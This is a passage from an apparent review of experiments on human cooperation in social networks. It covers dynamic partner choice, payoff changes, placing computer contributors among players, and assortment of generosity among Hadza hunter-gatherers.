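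These results also leave open whether network structure helps organisms that inherit their behaviour. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to humans and mention microbes as a possible exception. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* cites a 2013 study by Hol and co-authors, which reported that spatial structure facilitated cooperation in a bacterial community.

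### Networks that people can change

Cooperation is easier to sustain when people can change their neighbours. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) used a donation game in which participants had an average of 3.25 neighbours. The benefit-to-cost ratio was 2, too low for a fixed network of that kind to help cooperation. Cooperation failed when links changed rarely but stayed high when they changed often. Participants tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. However, the computer chose which links they could change, and nobody could refuse a new link.

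Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, gave people more control over their links. The study had 108 participants, many of whom played repeatedly, and 94 games, each with 24 players and 12 rounds. Everyone started with five neighbours. Players could see what everyone in the group had done in up to five previous rounds, and could choose whom to drop and whom to approach. Either player could end a link, but both had to agree to a new one.

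Cooperation declined on fixed networks. When players could change links at least every three rounds, it stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, then collapsed towards the end. Players who simply copied successful neighbours would have had no reason to change just because the game was about to finish, so many participants must have been cooperating partly to keep or attract partners.

Players used their power to exclude defectors less than in the models. When cooperators could change links every round, they accepted about 40% of defectors' proposals, even though they lost a point per round on each such link. They also rarely dropped defectors. Wang, Suri and Watts suspected that the payoffs were the reason, so in 12 of the 94 games they made links to defectors worse for everyone.

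| | Original payoffs | Modified payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 4 each | 4 each |
| Cooperator who meets a defector | −1 | −5 |
| Defector who meets a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Two defectors | 1 each | −1 each |
| Share of link changes that were deletions | 10% | 22% |

Under the original payoffs, a cooperator with one link change left gained 4 points per round by adding a cooperator but only 1 by dropping a defector. Under the modified payoffs, dropping the defector gained 5 points. In seven of the nine games that Wang, Suri and Watts count, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. The modified payoffs also made having no link better than mutual defection. In the earlier model of mutual consent, this kind of outside option determined whether rare cooperators could be selective about partners without losing out.

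The experiment supports an assumption that seemed odd in the model of selective assortment, that defectors look for other defectors. With the original payoffs, defectors were more than twice as likely to propose a link to another defector as to a cooperator. This may be because they expected cooperators to turn them down, and a rejected proposal used up one of their link changes.

### How fast links need to change

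Rand, Arbesman and Christakis found no significant increase in cooperation at the slower of the two rates of link changes they tried, which seemed to support models where links must change faster than some threshold for cooperation to benefit. Wang, Suri and Watts found no such threshold. One change every three rounds, or only three per player in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes helped further, but by less and less. They attribute the difference between the two studies to letting people choose their partners and refuse new ones, so that each change did more to separate cooperators from defectors.

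*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* instead found the most cooperation at intermediate rates of change. The best rate therefore differs across the experiments, as it did across the models. How much control people have over each change probably matters as much as how often they can make one.

Being able to move does not give people the same control. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a partly empty grid while playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mobility had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds because cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating exploitation, whereas altruists at the border in the circle model keep giving.

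People also seem to copy their neighbours less when links change easily. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* found that both cooperation and selfishness spread between neighbours in fairly fixed networks. In more fluid networks, only selfishness spread, and people were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did.

In most of these experiments, people also knew something about others' past behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether this information or the freedom to change links raised cooperation. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, by David Melamed and colleagues, varied the two separately with 2,675 participants. Reputation affected whom people chose as partners, but only the freedom to change links raised cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with Gallo and Yan's finding that public records almost doubled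 cooperation in networks where people could choose their links. At the least, cooperation does not always require public records.

Unlike Suri and Watts, Melamed and colleagues found that clustering predicted cooperation in fixed networks, where links could not change. According to Northwestern University's summary, fixed networks did as well as changing ones in a "targeted choice" condition. The name suggests that people could treat each neighbour differently. If so, withholding help from a defector may be as useful as cutting the link. Most experiments on fixed networks rule this out by making players choose one action for all their neighbours.

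In these studies, people could mostly create assortment by choosing their partners. The studies don't test whether the resulting advantage would make cooperators more common over generations, as the evolutionary models predict, because participants' earnings don't determine who leaves the game or reproduces. Most of the studies also give participants free information about possible partners, unlike the experiment with inspection fees.

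### Placing people next to contributors

Experimenters can also choose who is matched with contributors. Yang, Yue and Yu paired people with similar histories of cooperation and reported that cooperation rose. This design tests whether people respond when cooperation is rewarded with a better partner, but it assumes there is an organiser with accurate records.

Suri and Watts controlled people's neighbours more directly by adding four computer players who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. They placed these players so that nearly every human had exactly one as a neighbour. People contributed more next to a full contributor and less next to a free-rider. The effect was no larger in networks with many triangles. Triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike, but this could lower contributions as easily as raise them.

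They then put the four full contributors in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two as neighbours and others had none. People next to two gave more than people next to none, but less than people next to one had given in the earlier games. People two steps away from a full contributor gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in games without computer players. Having many generous neighbours seems to tempt people to free-ride.

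Spreading contributors out would therefore be better for encouraging others to give, whereas in most models contributors do best in clusters. These results are compatible because the computer players kept contributing however little they earned, so the experiment measured their influence on others and not whether they could survive.

Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, classified participants as prosocial or egoistic, then put them in changing networks made up entirely of one type or half of each. This design tests whether partner choice works only by giving egoists a reason to behave well. If so, networks of egoists should also cooperate. Judging by its title, the paper found that prosocial preferences matter, which suggests that incentives alone don't explain cooperation.

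### Assortment among the Hadza

The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, live in camps whose membership changes often. *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers* (Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues, 2012) measured their cooperation by donations in a public goods game. Donations varied a lot between camps but little within them. This is assortment in Cooper and Wallace's sense, since generous people tended to live with other generous people.

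In most of the models, such a pattern would mean that cooperators had stayed near their relatives or sought one another out. Smith et al. (2018), in *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, tested this with data on the same people over time as they moved between camps. The best predictor of how much a person gave was how much their current campmates gave on average. The findings did not fit models with stable cooperative and selfish types, including models of partner choice. They were more consistent with reciprocity and with people adopting local norms.

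People may therefore be grouped with others who cooperate about as much as they do, even if cooperators did not seek each other out. The rule ab > c, however, assumes that each player's behaviour stays the same when its neighbours change. If a generous person gives less after moving to a less generous camp, the index measured in any one year does not show how an altruist whose behaviour stayed fixed would fare. Donations in a game are also only a rough guide to how people share food or work in daily life.
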